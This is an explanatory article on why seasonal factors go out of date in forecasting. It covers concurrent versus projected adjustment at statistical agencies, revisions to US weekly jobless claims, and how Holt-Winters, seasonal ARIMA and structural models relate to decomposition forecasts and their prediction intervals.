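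Some newer models let the seasonal parameters vary over time. *Time-Varying Multi-Seasonal ARMA Models* (2026) tested one on simulated monthly data, and the model tracked both rapid and slow shifts. The test series had 500 observations, or almost 42 years, and few business series are that long.

A level shift, such as the one from the company's contract, does not change the seasonal pattern, so the forecaster should remove it before decomposing the series. The Irish model for total retail sales includes a level shift in January 2009, three one-month outliers, and the terms for the new July peak.

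### When the swings grow with the level

Growth can make a seasonal estimate out of date even if the seasonal pattern stays the same as a percentage of the trend. Suppose a peak is 10 units above the trend and grows by 10 percent a year along with sales. A forecast that still adds 10 will be too low by 1 after one year, 2.1 after two and 6.1 after five. Unlike the error from random drift, this error has the same sign every year.

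Averaging several years makes the error larger here, because the peaks are growing and every older year is too low. The last three peaks were 8.3, 9.1 and 10. Their average is 9.1, which is 1.9 below next year's peak of 11. A six-year average is 3.0 too low. The averaging length that was best for random drift is therefore a poor choice for this series.

The multiplicative form removes the problem if the seasonal swing is proportional to the level of the series, but it cannot handle zero or negative values, according to the ONS, Britain's statistics office.

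### Checks a forecaster can run

The forecaster can start by making forecasts from several past origins and sorting the errors by season. An outdated seasonal estimate gives errors of the same sign in the same season year after year. When a peak has moved, the forecasts are too high in the old month and too low in the new one. Small biases are hard to confirm. In the January example, the sales forecast has an error variance of about 135, so the average of three yearly errors has a standard error of about 6.7. An apparent bias smaller than about 13 could easily be due to chance.

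A forecaster can check staleness more directly by repeating the forecasts with seasonal estimates that are one year older and the same trend forecasts. The difference in mean squared error between the two runs, pooled over all seasons and origins, estimates the yearly drift variance. If the older estimates barely raise the error, the pattern is stable and the forecaster can average over more years.

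A seasonal sub-series plot has a separate line for each season, with years along the bottom and detrended values up the side. A stable pattern gives flat lines with some scatter, and drift makes them wander. A one-off event shows up as a single spike, while a peak that moves to another season shows up as a step down in one line and a step up in another. In Harvey's plot of UK marriages, the first- and second-quarter lines switch abruptly in 1969. If the seasonal swings grow with the level of the series, the lines fan out. Dividing each year's seasonal range by that year's average level shows whether the swings grow in proportion to the level.

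The plot should use raw detrended values because X-11's centered 3×3 average makes a sudden break look like gradual drift. It turns a step of 9 into a ramp of 1, 3, 6, 8 and 9 that begins two years before the change.

Canova and Hansen also published a formal test in 1995 of whether the seasonal pattern is constant. It fits a fixed pattern and keeps a running total of the remaining errors at each seasonal frequency. If the pattern is fixed, these totals stay small. On UK marriages, a version of the test gave 6.96, against a 5 percent critical value of 1.00. Harvey also applied this kind of test to Spanish interest rates from 1977 to 2001. It gave 1.17 and 1.02 under two settings, just enough to reject a constant pattern. The series had a fairly strong seasonal pattern until the mid-1980s and almost none by the end, so a forecaster who averaged the whole history would have added a pattern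 that had almost disappeared.

Testing the seasonally adjusted series for leftover seasonality is less reliable. Bell explains that the usual adjustment methods remove any fixed seasonal effect completely, so a test over the whole span is likely to find nothing. In Wright's simulations, a test meant to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gave them only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the time. Bell therefore points to work that tests only part of the series, such as the last eight years, where stable years are less likely to mask a recent change.

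## Outdated seasonal factors in official statistics

For decades, statistical agencies adjusted new figures with seasonal estimates up to a year old, and some still do. Agencies revise their published figures as later data arrive, so researchers can measure how far off the old estimates were.

### Projected and concurrent factors

Traditionally, an agency runs its adjustment program once a year, usually on data through December, and projects seasonal factors for the next 12 months. It then divides each new figure by the projected factor for that month. By the following December, the projected factors are based on data that end a year earlier. With concurrent adjustment, the agency reruns the program every month on all the data, including the figure it is about to adjust.

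A projected factor is the same kind of estimate as the seasonal term in a decomposition forecast, because the agency computes it before the month's figure exists. A concurrent factor is calculated using that figure, so a forecaster cannot have one for the month being forecast.

Agencies used projected factors partly because computing power was limited. *An Evaluation of Concurrent Seasonal Adjustment For the Major Labor Force Series* (Methee and McIntire, 1987) reports that running X-11 every month for large numbers of series was out of the question on the computers of the mid-1960s. The other reason was public trust. If an agency publishes its factors in advance, nobody can suspect it of changing them on the day of release to improve a sensitive number such as the unemployment rate. A national commission recommended concurrent adjustment for that rate in 1979, but the Labor Department declined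 in 1981, citing the value of publishing factors ahead of time.

Other agencies adopted concurrent adjustment sooner. Statistics Canada chose it for most of its X-11-ARIMA series after tests in 1975. The Census Bureau began using it for some construction series in 1985 and had extended it to almost all its series by 1987. Census Bureau officials told Methee and McIntire's bureau that they had seen no harm to public confidence.

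### What agencies gained by updating

McKenzie (1984), in *Concurrent Seasonal Adjustment With Census X-11*, tested 21 Census Bureau series by replaying history. She gave X-11 seven years of data to start with for most series, then added one month at a time and recorded the adjusted value that each routine would have published first. She compared these values with the final adjustment, which X-11 produced once it had at least three more years of data. For 16 series on retail and wholesale trade, exports and manufacturing, the average errors relative to the yearly routine were:

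| When the program runs | Error in level | Error in monthly change |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every six months | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Every month, without the current figure | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Every month, with the current figure | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Almost all the gain came from including the current figure. Running the program 12 times a year instead of once helped very little if each run left out the current month's figure, as one would expect, because runs between February and December give X-11 no new January figure to average.

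The gain was 42 percent for car exports to Canada but 7 percent for grocery sales, whose pattern was so stable that any routine worked. Results were less favorable for the other five series, all from construction. For building permits for single-family homes in the North Central region, concurrent adjustment raised the error in the level by 17 percent. That series had a large irregular component and a fast-changing trend, but McKenzie could not fully explain the result.

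Pierce and McKenzie (1985), in *On Concurrent Seasonal Adjustment*, worked out the theory. They split the revision to a projected factor into the part that would have happened even with concurrent adjustment and the part that concurrent adjustment avoids. The two parts depend on different shocks, so their variances add. For the mth month of the year, the variance of the avoidable part is

$$\sigma^2(\mu_0^2 + \mu_1^2 + \dots + \mu_{m-1}^2)$$

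Here σ² is the variance of the surprise in each month's figure, and $\mu_j$ is the weight that the seasonal estimate gives to a surprise from j months earlier. The weight on the current month's surprise, $\mu_0$, is typically much larger than the weights on neighboring months. It appears in the sum for every month, so concurrent adjustment helps all year. Projecting seasonal factors every three or six months removes some of the small terms but not $\mu_0$.

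Concurrent adjustment uses raw figures as soon as they are published, and these first figures are often wrong. Pierce and McKenzie measured the effect on a Federal Reserve index of machinery production for 1977–1980. With final raw data, concurrent adjustment reduced the typical revision by 16 percent for the level and 43 percent for the monthly change. With the preliminary data the Federal Reserve had at the time, the reductions were 4 and 29 percent.

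Canadian trade figures show the same relationship. *Comparison of Revisions in Seasonally Adjusted External Trade Series* (Morry, 1992) compared the two routines on 13 series over the 16 months to April 1991. Concurrent adjustment cut revisions by 8.5 to 56 percent in 12 series and made no difference in the other. The gain was largest where Statistics Canada barely revised the raw data. Morry's fitted line gives a gain of about 38 percent when the raw data are not revised and zero when raw revisions average about 10 percent. The 38 percent figure agrees with an earlier Canadian finding of 30 to 40 percent.

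Only three of the 13 differences were statistically significant, and the design favored concurrent adjustment because Morry treated the April 1991 run as final, so the concurrent estimate for March 1991 had only one month to change. She also found that concurrent estimates changed direction more often as new data arrived, and suggested publishing revisions only for the first two months and at the end of the year.

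Bobbitt and Otto's 1990 Census Bureau study, *Effects of Forecasts on the Revisions of Concurrent Seasonally Adjusted Data*, tested forecast extension using only concurrent adjustments. It adjusted 40 series with no forecasts, with one year of forecasts, and with the three to five years that X-11's centered averages need. The longest extension cut revisions to the level by about 15 percent, and the first year of forecasts accounted for four-fifths of that reduction. The average cut in revisions to month-to-month changes was only 0.2 percent.

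At the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Methee and McIntire compared concurrent adjustment with the bureau's six-month projections on the 12 series behind the unemployment rate. From 1977 to 1982, concurrent adjustment led to smaller revisions to the level in 8 or 9 of the 12 series, depending on the year.

### Smaller revisions and better forecasts

All these studies measure how close a first estimate comes to a later one. The later estimate is better on average, but it isn't the true value, and it shares data with the concurrent estimate.

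Suppose a first-quarter figure is 9 units higher than the old pattern implies, and the outlier correction leaves it unchanged. The table shows how far each seasonal estimate moves under X-11's 3×3 average, depending on whether the change is a one-off or permanent. The final estimate uses two more years of data.

| | One-off movement of 9 | Permanent change of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| True seasonal effect | 0 | 9 |
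| Final estimate | 3 | 6 |
| Concurrent estimate | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Projected factor | 0 | 0 |

The concurrent estimate is closer to the final estimate than the projected factor is in both columns. In the first column, however, the projected factor is exactly right, and the concurrent estimate is closer only because it shares some noise with the final estimate. If the seasonal pattern drifts, part of the average gain over many years is a real improvement in accuracy. In the earlier January example, with a noise variance of 100 and a drift variance of 9, adding the current January to the smoothed estimate cuts its RMSE against the true effect by about 14 percent.

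Someone forecasting that January cannot get even the real part, because they do not have its figure yet. McKenzie's monthly run without the current figure is closest to a forecaster's position, and it was only 1 or 2 percent better than the yearly run. The improvement in a sales forecast would be smaller still, because her numbers leave out errors in the trend forecast and the month's irregular movement.

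Her test does not cover a forecaster who uses old factors to forecast the following year. Someone who forecasts January 2027 in June 2026 with factors from a December 2025 run leaves out the January 2026 figure. Rerunning the program in June would include that figure and avoid a full year of seasonal drift.

### Factors for weekly jobless claims

US initial jobless claims, the weekly count of people newly applying for unemployment insurance, still use projected factors. The Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration collects the counts from the states and publishes them each Thursday. Once a year, BLS projects the coming year's seasonal factors and revises the previous five years. It waits for data through the end of January so that the New Year spike in claims doesn't fall at the end of the series. From 2002 its method let the seasonal pattern, previously held fixed, change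 over time.

One argument for projected factors is the schedule, because state data arrive by noon on Tuesday for release at 8:30 a.m. on Thursday. BLS staff also worried that holidays affect weekly data more than monthly data, and that a holiday in the latest week could distort a concurrent factor.

Evans tested these worries in *Differences in Performance between Concurrent and Projected Seasonal Factors*, a 2012 BLS paper that used claims from 2000 to 2011 to compare concurrent adjustment with factors projected 13, 26 and 52 weeks ahead. Outside holiday weeks, the average year-end revision was 1.2 percent with concurrent adjustment and about 1.7 percent with any of the projections. The largest revision was 4.9 percent with concurrent adjustment and 8 percent or slightly more with the projections. Concurrent adjustment also gave smaller revisions in holiday weeks.

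Shortening the projection from 52 weeks to 13 brought no significant gain, as Pierce and McKenzie's theory would suggest. Evans called the result surprising and concluded that the obvious improvement was to switch to fully concurrent adjustment. He also found that concurrent adjustment gave smaller week-to-week changes in the adjusted series, averaging 3.5 percent compared with about 4.2 percent. The smaller changes are weaker evidence of accuracy, because a concurrent factor absorbs part of any unusual week, whether or not the movement was seasonal.

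### The pandemic and the 2020 switch

Seasonally adjusted initial unemployment claims in the United States rose from 211,000 in the week ending March 7, 2020, to 6,867,000 three weeks later. The seasonal factors for 2020 came from data through January, so they did not reflect the pandemic. Their multiplicative form was a bigger problem than their age, because it made the adjustment grow with the surge in claims.

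The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020), the release of September 3, has the figures needed to see the effect:

| Week ending | Type of factor | Unadjusted claims | Adjusted claims | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2019 | Multiplicative | 179,516 | 219,000 | 39,000 |
| August 22, 2020 | Multiplicative | 825,761 | 1,011,000 | 185,000 |
| August 29, 2020 | Additive | 833,352 | 881,000 | 48,000 |

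Claims are normally low in late August, so the adjustment raises the raw number. The factors in the first two rows are almost identical, at about 0.82. When claims were more than four times as high, the same factor added more than four times as many people. Nothing suggests that the usual late-summer drop in layoffs had grown that much. By the date of the third row, BLS had switched to additive factors.

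The switch also created a break in the series, because the department had not yet recalculated the earlier weeks. In the first week of additive adjustment, adjusted claims fell by 130,000 while the unadjusted count rose by 7,591. Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* put the new week at 883,000 using a consistent method, up from the week before.

Evans and Doherty, in *Seasonal Adjustment Methodology for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims Data*, write that the distortion was clear from March 2020, but that BLS could not act at once because it used projected factors. In Axios' *Labor Department admits seasonal adjustment distorted unemployment data* (2020), Erica Groshen, a former head of BLS, instead said that BLS had changed its own reports months earlier, and that the claims figures lagged because an administrative agency publishes them without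 national statisticians in charge. Either way, the yearly routine had no quick procedure for replacing factors already in use. Concurrent adjustment would not have fixed the problem by itself, because the new factors would still have been multiplicative. It could also have added a new error by immediately treating part of the surge as seasonal. Evans had raised this risk in 2012, using Hurricane Katrina and the September 11 attacks as examples.

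### The April 2023 revision

On April 6, 2023, the Labor Department raised its estimate of initial jobless claims for the week ending March 25 from 198,000 to 246,000 in its yearly revision. According to Axios' *Jobless claims aren't as low as they seemed*, the average for the first quarter rose from 194,000 to 220,000. The old figures had suggested an extraordinarily tight job market, but the revised average was close to the 2019 average of 218,000.

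Unadjusted claims in the week ending March 25 were about 224,000. The old factors therefore implied that late-March claims run about 26,000 above their underlying level, while the new ones implied that they run about 22,000 below it. The old factors would show a late-March peak if some of the surge of late March 2020 had entered the seasonal pattern.

The Department of Labor's *Revision to Seasonal Adjustment Factors* (2023) attributes the unusually large revisions to changes BLS made to the outliers in its models once the effects of the pandemic were clearer. A model can treat a sudden jump as a one-week outlier, a temporary change that fades over many weeks, or a permanent shift in level. In the spring of 2020 nobody could know which was right. Evans and Doherty explain that BLS had to replace the large level shifts in its models with one-week outliers and temporary changes, because the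 shifts could distort the adjusted data in later years.

BLS made several changes at once in 2023, so nobody can say exactly how much of the 48,000-claim revision each one caused. In Evans's 12 years of data, factors up to a year old led to revisions that averaged 1.7 percent in ordinary weeks, and the largest was about 8 percent. At a level of 198,000, those are about 3,400 and 16,000 claims. The 2023 revision was 24 percent. BLS also returned to multiplicative factors that year, but claims were back near their 2019 level, so the choice between additive and multiplicative should have mattered far less than in August 2020. Most of the revision therefore probably came from the treatment of outliers.

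The age of the factors still prolonged the damage, because a distorted pattern stays in use until the next yearly review. The factors behind the 198,000 figure were about a year old. They were newer than the factors used in spring 2020, which contained no pandemic data, but the pandemic data had probably made them worse.

Mutikani (2023) reported for Reuters that the revised figures mostly showed claims rising from mid-February, in line with other signs of a slowing labor market. Lou Crandall, an economist at Wrightson ICAP, thought that the new seasonal factors might overstate the rise but captured the direction of claims better than the old ones.

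The published series now combines additive and multiplicative seasonal factors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims* explains that additive factors cover the weeks ending March 21, 2020 through June 19, 2021, and that BLS will not revise them again. Multiplicative factors cover the weeks before and after.

### The 2024 model and the 2026 revision

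In March 2024 BLS replaced its locally weighted regressions with a structural time series model, which has separate parts for the trend, seasonal component, irregular movements, holidays and outliers, all estimated together. The seasonal component is a sum of sine and cosine waves whose sizes can change over time, which suits data with 52 weeks in some years and 53 in others.

BLS has switched to this model but still projects its seasonal factors a year ahead. It could produce concurrent factors instead, because the model uses the Kalman filter, which updates its estimates each time an observation arrives.

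Outdated seasonal factors can have little effect in a calmer period, as the yearly revision of March 19, 2026 shows. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) revised the factors from 2021 forward. The estimate for the latest week already published stayed at 213,000, and the four-week average fell from 212,000 to 211,500. In the 2023 revision, which followed the same routine and replaced factors of about the same age, the four-week average rose from 198,250 to 242,000. Revisions of opposite sign may have canceled within the 2026 average.

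### One week's seasonal expectation

The 2026 release also contains a decomposition forecast. Unadjusted claims were 207,252 in the week ending March 7. Repeating the last adjusted value and applying the new seasonal factors gives a forecast of 198,501 for the following week, a fall of 8,751. Claims actually fell by 16,882, to 190,370, which was 4 percent below the forecast. Adjusted claims therefore also fell by about 4 percent, from 213,000 to 205,000.

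The miss is not evidence that the factors were bad. BLS had just issued them, and the drop they implied was close to the fall of 6,609 between the same two weeks of 2025. The forecast assumes that only the season changes between weeks. Manufacturing layoffs in Missouri and Virginia had raised claims by 5,577 in the week ending March 7. The following week, claims in those two states fell by 4,884, more than half the miss, while claims in Kentucky rose by 3,310. Seasonal factors should not predict these changes. The two weekly totals are also not quite comparable, because states first report claims by the state that pays the benefit and a week later by the state where the claimant lives.

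A miss of this size is also common. Adjusted claims had moved by 8,000 or more in 19 of the previous 52 weeks. Evans and Sverchkov's *Variance Estimation for Weekly Seasonally Adjusted National UI Claims Series* estimated the uncertainty in these weekly changes and found that most were not statistically significant.

A long disagreement with other data would be much better evidence against the seasonal factors. Early in 2023, adjusted jobless claims were below 200,000 in many weeks while companies were announcing layoffs. The day before the revision, Ronnie Walker of Goldman Sachs told clients not to be surprised if claims jumped, and said higher numbers would fit better with the layoff notices companies had been filing.

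## Forecasting the series with a single seasonal model

Seasonal factors go out of date because people estimate them separately and may not update them for a year. A forecaster can avoid this by fitting one model to the observed series, so that each new figure updates the level, slope and seasonal pattern together. The usual choices are Holt-Winters smoothing, a seasonal ARIMA model and a structural model.

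### Holt-Winters smoothing

Holt-Winters smoothing adds a seasonal term to Holt's level and slope. Goodwin, in *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing*, credits the basic structure to Holt (1957) and his student Peter Winters (1960). In a memoir, Holt recalled that the aim was to find a feasible way to forecast sales product by product.

SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives the additive version. In the notation used for the trend forecasts, it is

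$$\ell_t = (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}) + \alpha(y_t - S_{t-m})$$
$$b_t = \gamma(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)b_{t-1}$$
$$S_t = \delta(y_t - \ell_t) + (1-\delta)S_{t-m}$$
$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \ell_T + h b_T + S_{T+h-m\lceil h/m \rceil}$$

The last line is again the decomposition forecast, which adds the level, $h$ times the slope, and last year's estimate of the seasonal effect for the same season. The equations for the level and slope are Holt's method applied to $y_t - S_{t-m}$, the new figure minus last year's seasonal effect. Only the equation for $S_t$ is new, and it revises each seasonal effect whenever that season recurs.

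The equations are easier to follow in terms of the forecast error $e_t$, the new figure minus the forecast made one period earlier:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \alpha\gamma e_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-m} + \delta(1-\alpha)e_t$$

The model corrects each part by a fixed share of the same error. Suppose the shares are 0.3 for the level, 0.1 for the slope and 0.2 for the season. The company with a trend of 120 and growth of 2 a quarter had a first-quarter forecast of 132. If sales turn out to be 136, the error is 4.

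| Part | Expected before the new figure | Change | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 122 | +1.2 | 123.2 |
| Slope | 2 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| First-quarter effect | 10 | +0.8 | 10.8 |

The updated level and seasonal effect add up to 134, and the method leaves the other 2 units of the 136 as irregular.

The forecast for the second quarter is 123.2 + 2.4 − 4 = 121.6. A decomposition forecast that applies Holt's method with the same weights to the adjusted series, and keeps the old seasonal effects, is also 121.6, because the first quarter's error does not change the second-quarter effect. The two methods first differ in their forecasts for next year's first quarter, where Holt-Winters gives 123.2 + 4 × 2.4 + 10.8 = 143.6 and decomposition gives 142.8. Before the new figure came in, the forecast for that quarter was 140, so the error raised the Holt-Winters forecast by 2.8 through the level and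 trend and by 0.8 through the seasonal effect.

If the extra 4 units were a one-off, these adjustments are a mistake. Goodwin warns that one unusual value can distort the level, the trend or the seasonal pattern, and the basic Holt-Winters equations have no outlier correction. Rerunning STL or X-11 after the first quarter would also update the seasonal effect, and might detect the outlier. It would also revise the estimates for earlier years, which Holt-Winters never does.

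In the multiplicative version, the forecast is $(\ell_T + h b_T)$ times the seasonal factor. The method divides the error by the seasonal factor before updating the level, so an error of 4 in a quarter with a factor of 0.8 counts as 5.

Software differs in how it writes the seasonal equation. The textbook section *Holt-Winters’ seasonal method* applies the seasonal weight to the whole error, while SAS applies it to the error that remains after the level has changed. To give the season a 0.2 share of the error, the textbook version needs a weight of 0.2 and the SAS version needs 0.29. The same fitted pattern can therefore have different weights in different programs.

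Fitting the method to a short series is hard. The forecaster needs three weights, a starting level, a starting slope and m starting seasonal effects, or 17 numbers in all for monthly data. Nau calls the estimation tricky and choosing starting values for the seasonal indices even trickier, and says that some software produces "crazy results."

### Seasonal ARIMA models

A seasonal ARIMA model has no separate seasonal component. It predicts the next value from recent values and errors and from those of a year ago. The most common version is ARIMA(0,1,1)(0,1,1), where the first bracket describes the link between neighboring periods and the second the link between the same season in neighboring years. Each bracket specifies one difference and one past error. Forecasters call it the airline model, because Box and Jenkins fitted it to the logarithms of monthly airline passenger numbers. The forecast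 one step ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = y_T + (y_{T+1-m} - y_{T-m}) - \theta e_T - \Theta e_{T+1-m} + \theta\Theta e_{T-m}$$

It starts from the latest figure and adds last year's change between the same two seasons. The error terms then take out some of the noise in those figures. (Here θ has a minus sign, the usual convention for this model, and so the opposite sign from the nonseasonal ARIMA formula given earlier.)

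The seasonal parameter Θ is the one that model-based adjustment uses, and it again sets how much of last year's surprise the forecast keeps. Suppose θ = 0 and a one-off order raised the company's first-quarter sales last year from 124, which the model had forecast, to 132. Sales in the quarter before were 118, and the latest figure is 126. The forecast for the coming first quarter is

$$126 + (132 - 118) - 8\Theta = 140 - 8\Theta$$

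At Θ = 0 the forecast is 140, which includes the whole one-off order. At Θ = 0.8 it is 133.6, and as Θ approaches 1 it approaches 132, the correct figure. If the extra 8 units were instead a lasting change in the first-quarter effect, 140 would be correct, and a Θ near 1 would make the forecast too low. At Θ = 1 the seasonal error term cancels the seasonal difference, and the model has a fixed seasonal pattern.

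For the carbon dioxide readings at Alert, *Seasonal Models* reports an estimate of 0.82 for Θ, with a standard error of 0.11. At 0.82, the weight on a past year's seasonal value halves about every three and a half years. The range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from about 0.6 to above 1, so even 11 years of monthly data with a very clear seasonal pattern aren't enough to distinguish a slowly changing pattern from a fixed one.

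Beyond the first m + 1 periods, the error terms drop out, and each quarter-to-quarter change in the forecast equals the change a year earlier. The forecast is then a straight line plus a repeating pattern, the same shape as a decomposition forecast.

Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, says a model must include a seasonal difference if the seasonal pattern is strong and stable, because otherwise the pattern dies out in long-term forecasts. Without the difference, the simplest seasonal model forecasts next January's deviation from the series average as Φ times last January's. With Φ = 0.75, if last January was 10 above average, the forecast is 7.5 above average for next January and 5.6 for the January after.

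Holt-Winters and the airline model are close relatives. Nau describes them as similar in how they estimate a changing trend and season, and the additive Holt-Winters method has an exact ARIMA equivalent, which SAS gives. Write $w_t$ for the quarterly series after one ordinary and one seasonal difference. With the error shares of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, Holt-Winters is the model

$$w_t = e_t - 0.6e_{t-1} + 0.1e_{t-2} + 0.1e_{t-3} - 0.7e_{t-4} + 0.5e_{t-5}$$

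and the airline model with θ = 0.6 and Θ = 0.7 is

$$w_t = e_t - 0.6e_{t-1} - 0.7e_{t-4} + 0.42e_{t-5}$$

The airline model needs two parameters, however long the seasonal period, and no starting seasonal effects. But it doesn't give an explicit effect for each season, so you have to explain a low July forecast to a manager in terms of last July's error.

### Structural models

A structural model keeps the visible components and gives each its own equation, with its own random disturbance. A simple version is

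$$y_t = \mu_t + S_t + I_t$$
$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \zeta_t$$
$$S_t = -(S_{t-1} + \dots + S_{t-m+1}) + \omega_t$$

The seasonal equation makes any m consecutive seasonal effects sum to a random disturbance with mean zero. The model's disturbances are uncorrelated with one another. A component whose disturbance variance is zero is fixed, so a forecaster can use the data to judge whether the seasonal pattern changes. Evans and Doherty describe a model of weekly jobless claims that has the same kind of trend but builds its seasonal component from waves.

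The Kalman filter updates the structural model by comparing each new figure with the forecast and dividing the error among the components, as Holt-Winters does. In Holt-Winters the forecaster sets the shares directly or fits them, while in a structural model they follow from the variances. If the irregular variance is large, every component gets a small share. The shares also start high and settle at lower values as the history grows, because the first few years give little information about the seasonal pattern.

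The sum of a random-walk trend, a seasonal random walk and independent noise is very similar to the airline model. *Seasonal Models* shows that after an ordinary and a seasonal difference, this sum has correlations only at lags 1, m − 1, m and m + 1, the same lags as in the airline model.

### The other meaning of "direct"

Forecasters often call a single-model forecast direct, and Bell and Sotiris use the word for a seasonal ARIMA forecast of the unadjusted data. In machine learning, a direct forecast usually uses a separate model for each horizon, such as one for next quarter and another for the same quarter next year. A recursive forecast uses one model that predicts a single step, then treats its own forecasts as data to predict further ahead. In machine learning terms, a seasonal ARIMA forecast is recursive.

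Using a separate model for each horizon avoids compounding the errors of a bad one-step model, but it uses the data less efficiently. With 12 quarters of history, a model for four quarters ahead can be fitted to only eight pairs of observations, and its forecast may be inconsistent with the one for three quarters ahead.

### When the two approaches agree

Suppose one joint model describes the trend, the season and the irregular part. Write $D_T$ for the data up to the forecast origin. The best forecast, in the sense of the smallest expected squared error, is the expected value given those data, and

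$$E[y_{T+h} \mid D_T] = E[\mu_{T+h} \mid D_T] + E[S_{T+h} \mid D_T] + E[I_{T+h} \mid D_T]$$

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the parts depend on one another. The single-model forecast is the expected value of the series, so it equals the sum of the expected values of the trend, seasonal and irregular parts. If the irregular part is white noise (noise that past data can't predict), its expected value is zero, and the single-model forecast equals a decomposition forecast at every horizon.

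In the company's updated Holt-Winters forecast, for example, the trend forecasts for the next four quarters are 125.6, 128, 130.4 and 132.8, and the seasonal effects are −4, −12, +6 and +10.8. Adding them gives 121.6, 116, 136.4 and 143.6, which are the forecasts the method already produces.

The same holds for a seasonal ARIMA model, although its formula has no components. SEATS, the model-based adjustment procedure in the Census Bureau's program, derives its seasonal and trend filters from the coefficients of the fitted ARIMA model, according to edX's *The ARIMA Model*. If the forecaster takes every component's forecast from that model, the sum is the ARIMA forecast. More than one split into components can fit the same ARIMA model, because some of the noise could belong to the trend, the season or the irregular part. SEATS has a rule for choosing a split, and the choice affects the published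 seasonal factors but not the total forecast.

So decomposition by itself does not change the accuracy of a point forecast. Bell and Hillmer argued that seasonally adjusted data are useful to an unsophisticated user only if adjustment loses little information. A forecaster who takes the components from one joint model loses no information. Any difference in accuracy must come from a step that departs from the joint model, which can help if that model is wrong.

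### What breaks the agreement

In practice, most decomposition forecasts don't fully match a single seasonal model, most often because their trend model doesn't match the seasonal one. Bell and Sotiris fitted seasonal ARIMA models with one ordinary and one 12-month difference to 19 US economic series. Each 12-month difference already contains an ordinary one, so the matching model for the seasonally adjusted series has two ordinary differences and, for the airline model, also uses the last two errors. But Bell and Sotiris forecast the adjusted series with simpler models, three of which had only one difference, to imitate what users of published data would do. They point out that forecasts of the trend and of the adjusted series would be identical if both came from the joint model, but not with these simpler models.

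For the company, Holt's method with a level of 120 and a slope of 2 gives a forecast of 134 for the fourth quarter ahead. A damped trend with φ = 0.9 and the same seasonal effects gives 132.2, a mismatch of 1.8.

Estimating the trend and seasonal parts separately also makes the two methods' forecasts differ, even when their models match. Holt-Winters and ARIMA software chooses weights to reduce errors in forecasting the observed series. A decomposition forecaster chooses the trend model's weights to fit the adjusted series, whose past values already contain information from later years. If one January has an irregular movement, that January's seasonal estimate absorbs part of it, and seasonal adjustment then removes that part from the series. The trend model is therefore fitted to data with less noise than the next observation will have.

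Holding the seasonal effects fixed is the other common cause of the gap. In the example, it accounts for 0.8 units after one error of 4, and the gap grows if several first-quarter forecasts in a row are wrong in the same direction.

Multiplication breaks the rule as well. The expected value of a product is

$$E[\mu S] = E[\mu]\,E[S] + \text{Cov}(\mu, S)$$

so a trend forecast times a seasonal factor is the expected value only if the errors in the two are uncorrelated. Taking logarithms restores the sum, but converting back gives the median rather than the average. If the error in the logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average outcome is about 2 percent above the converted forecast. A retailer who adds up converted forecasts for hundreds of products will be too low in total. This applies equally to a decomposition forecast and to a single model fitted to logarithms.

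### Prediction intervals

Two methods with identical forecasts can still report very different uncertainty. A decomposition forecast has an error $u_A$ from the seasonally adjusted series and an error $u_S$ from the season, and the variance of their sum is

$$\text{Var}(u_A + u_S) = \text{Var}(u_A) + \text{Var}(u_S) + 2\,\text{Cov}(u_A, u_S)$$

The covariance measures whether the two errors tend to have the same sign. The table gives the standard deviation of the total when $u_A$ has a standard deviation of 10. Software that ignores the seasonal error reports 10 in every case.

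| Standard deviation of the seasonal error | Correlation −0.3 | No correlation | Correlation +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 14.6 |

The sign of the covariance depends on the season being forecast. Suppose the estimate of the company's fourth-quarter effect is 2 too high, so the other three effects, which must offset it, are each 2/3 too low. The last observation is a fourth quarter, so its adjusted value is 118 instead of 120, and extending it with growth of 2 a quarter gives a trend forecast that is 2 too low in every later quarter. In next year's fourth quarter, the errors in the trend forecast and the seasonal effect cancel, and the forecast of 134 is correct. In the first quarter, both errors lower the forecast, which is 129.3 instead of 132.

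### What the software leaves out

R's `stlf()` function automates the decomposition forecast. It shifts the interval for the adjusted series by the seasonal estimate, leaving out uncertainty in that estimate. OTexts defends this shortcut because seasonal errors are comparatively small. STL also produces no standard error for the seasonal estimate, so the function has no measure of that uncertainty to include in the interval.

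The defense is reasonable for a series with a wandering trend. In the January example from the discussion of seasonal drift, the noise variance is 100 and the seasonal error variance is 34.8 under the best smoothing weight. If the trend forecast has an error variance of 900, leaving out the seasonal error makes the interval less than 2 percent too narrow. If the trend forecast is almost perfect, as it can be one month ahead, the interval is 14 percent too narrow, and a nominal 95 percent interval covers the outcome about 91 percent of the time. If the forecaster also copies last January's raw detrended value, the seasonal error variance is 109 and coverage falls to about 82 percent. The approximation therefore fails for short horizons, short or noisy histories, and patterns that change quickly.

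*R/model_decomposition.R*, a source file in the newer R package fabletools, fits a model to each component and adds the models together, using a seasonal naive model for any seasonal component the user leaves unspecified. In *fable*, a forum exchange with Amarjit, the developer explained that the package includes the covariance term when it computes the variance of a sum of normally distributed forecasts. It takes the correlation from the models' residuals on the data used to fit them. Amarjit had tried the correlation of later forecast errors and got a standard deviation of 2.66 one step ahead, against the package's 2.63. Using the fitted residuals instead reproduced the package's figures.

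This gives the season its own variance, but the estimate is often poor. The documentation's example uses an STL window of infinite length, which makes the seasonal component identical every year. A seasonal naive model then fits it perfectly, so the estimated variance is zero. With a shorter window, the variance reflects how much the smoothed estimates change from year to year rather than their error. The calculation also applies one correlation to all horizons, although the company's example shows that its sign can change from one quarter to the next.

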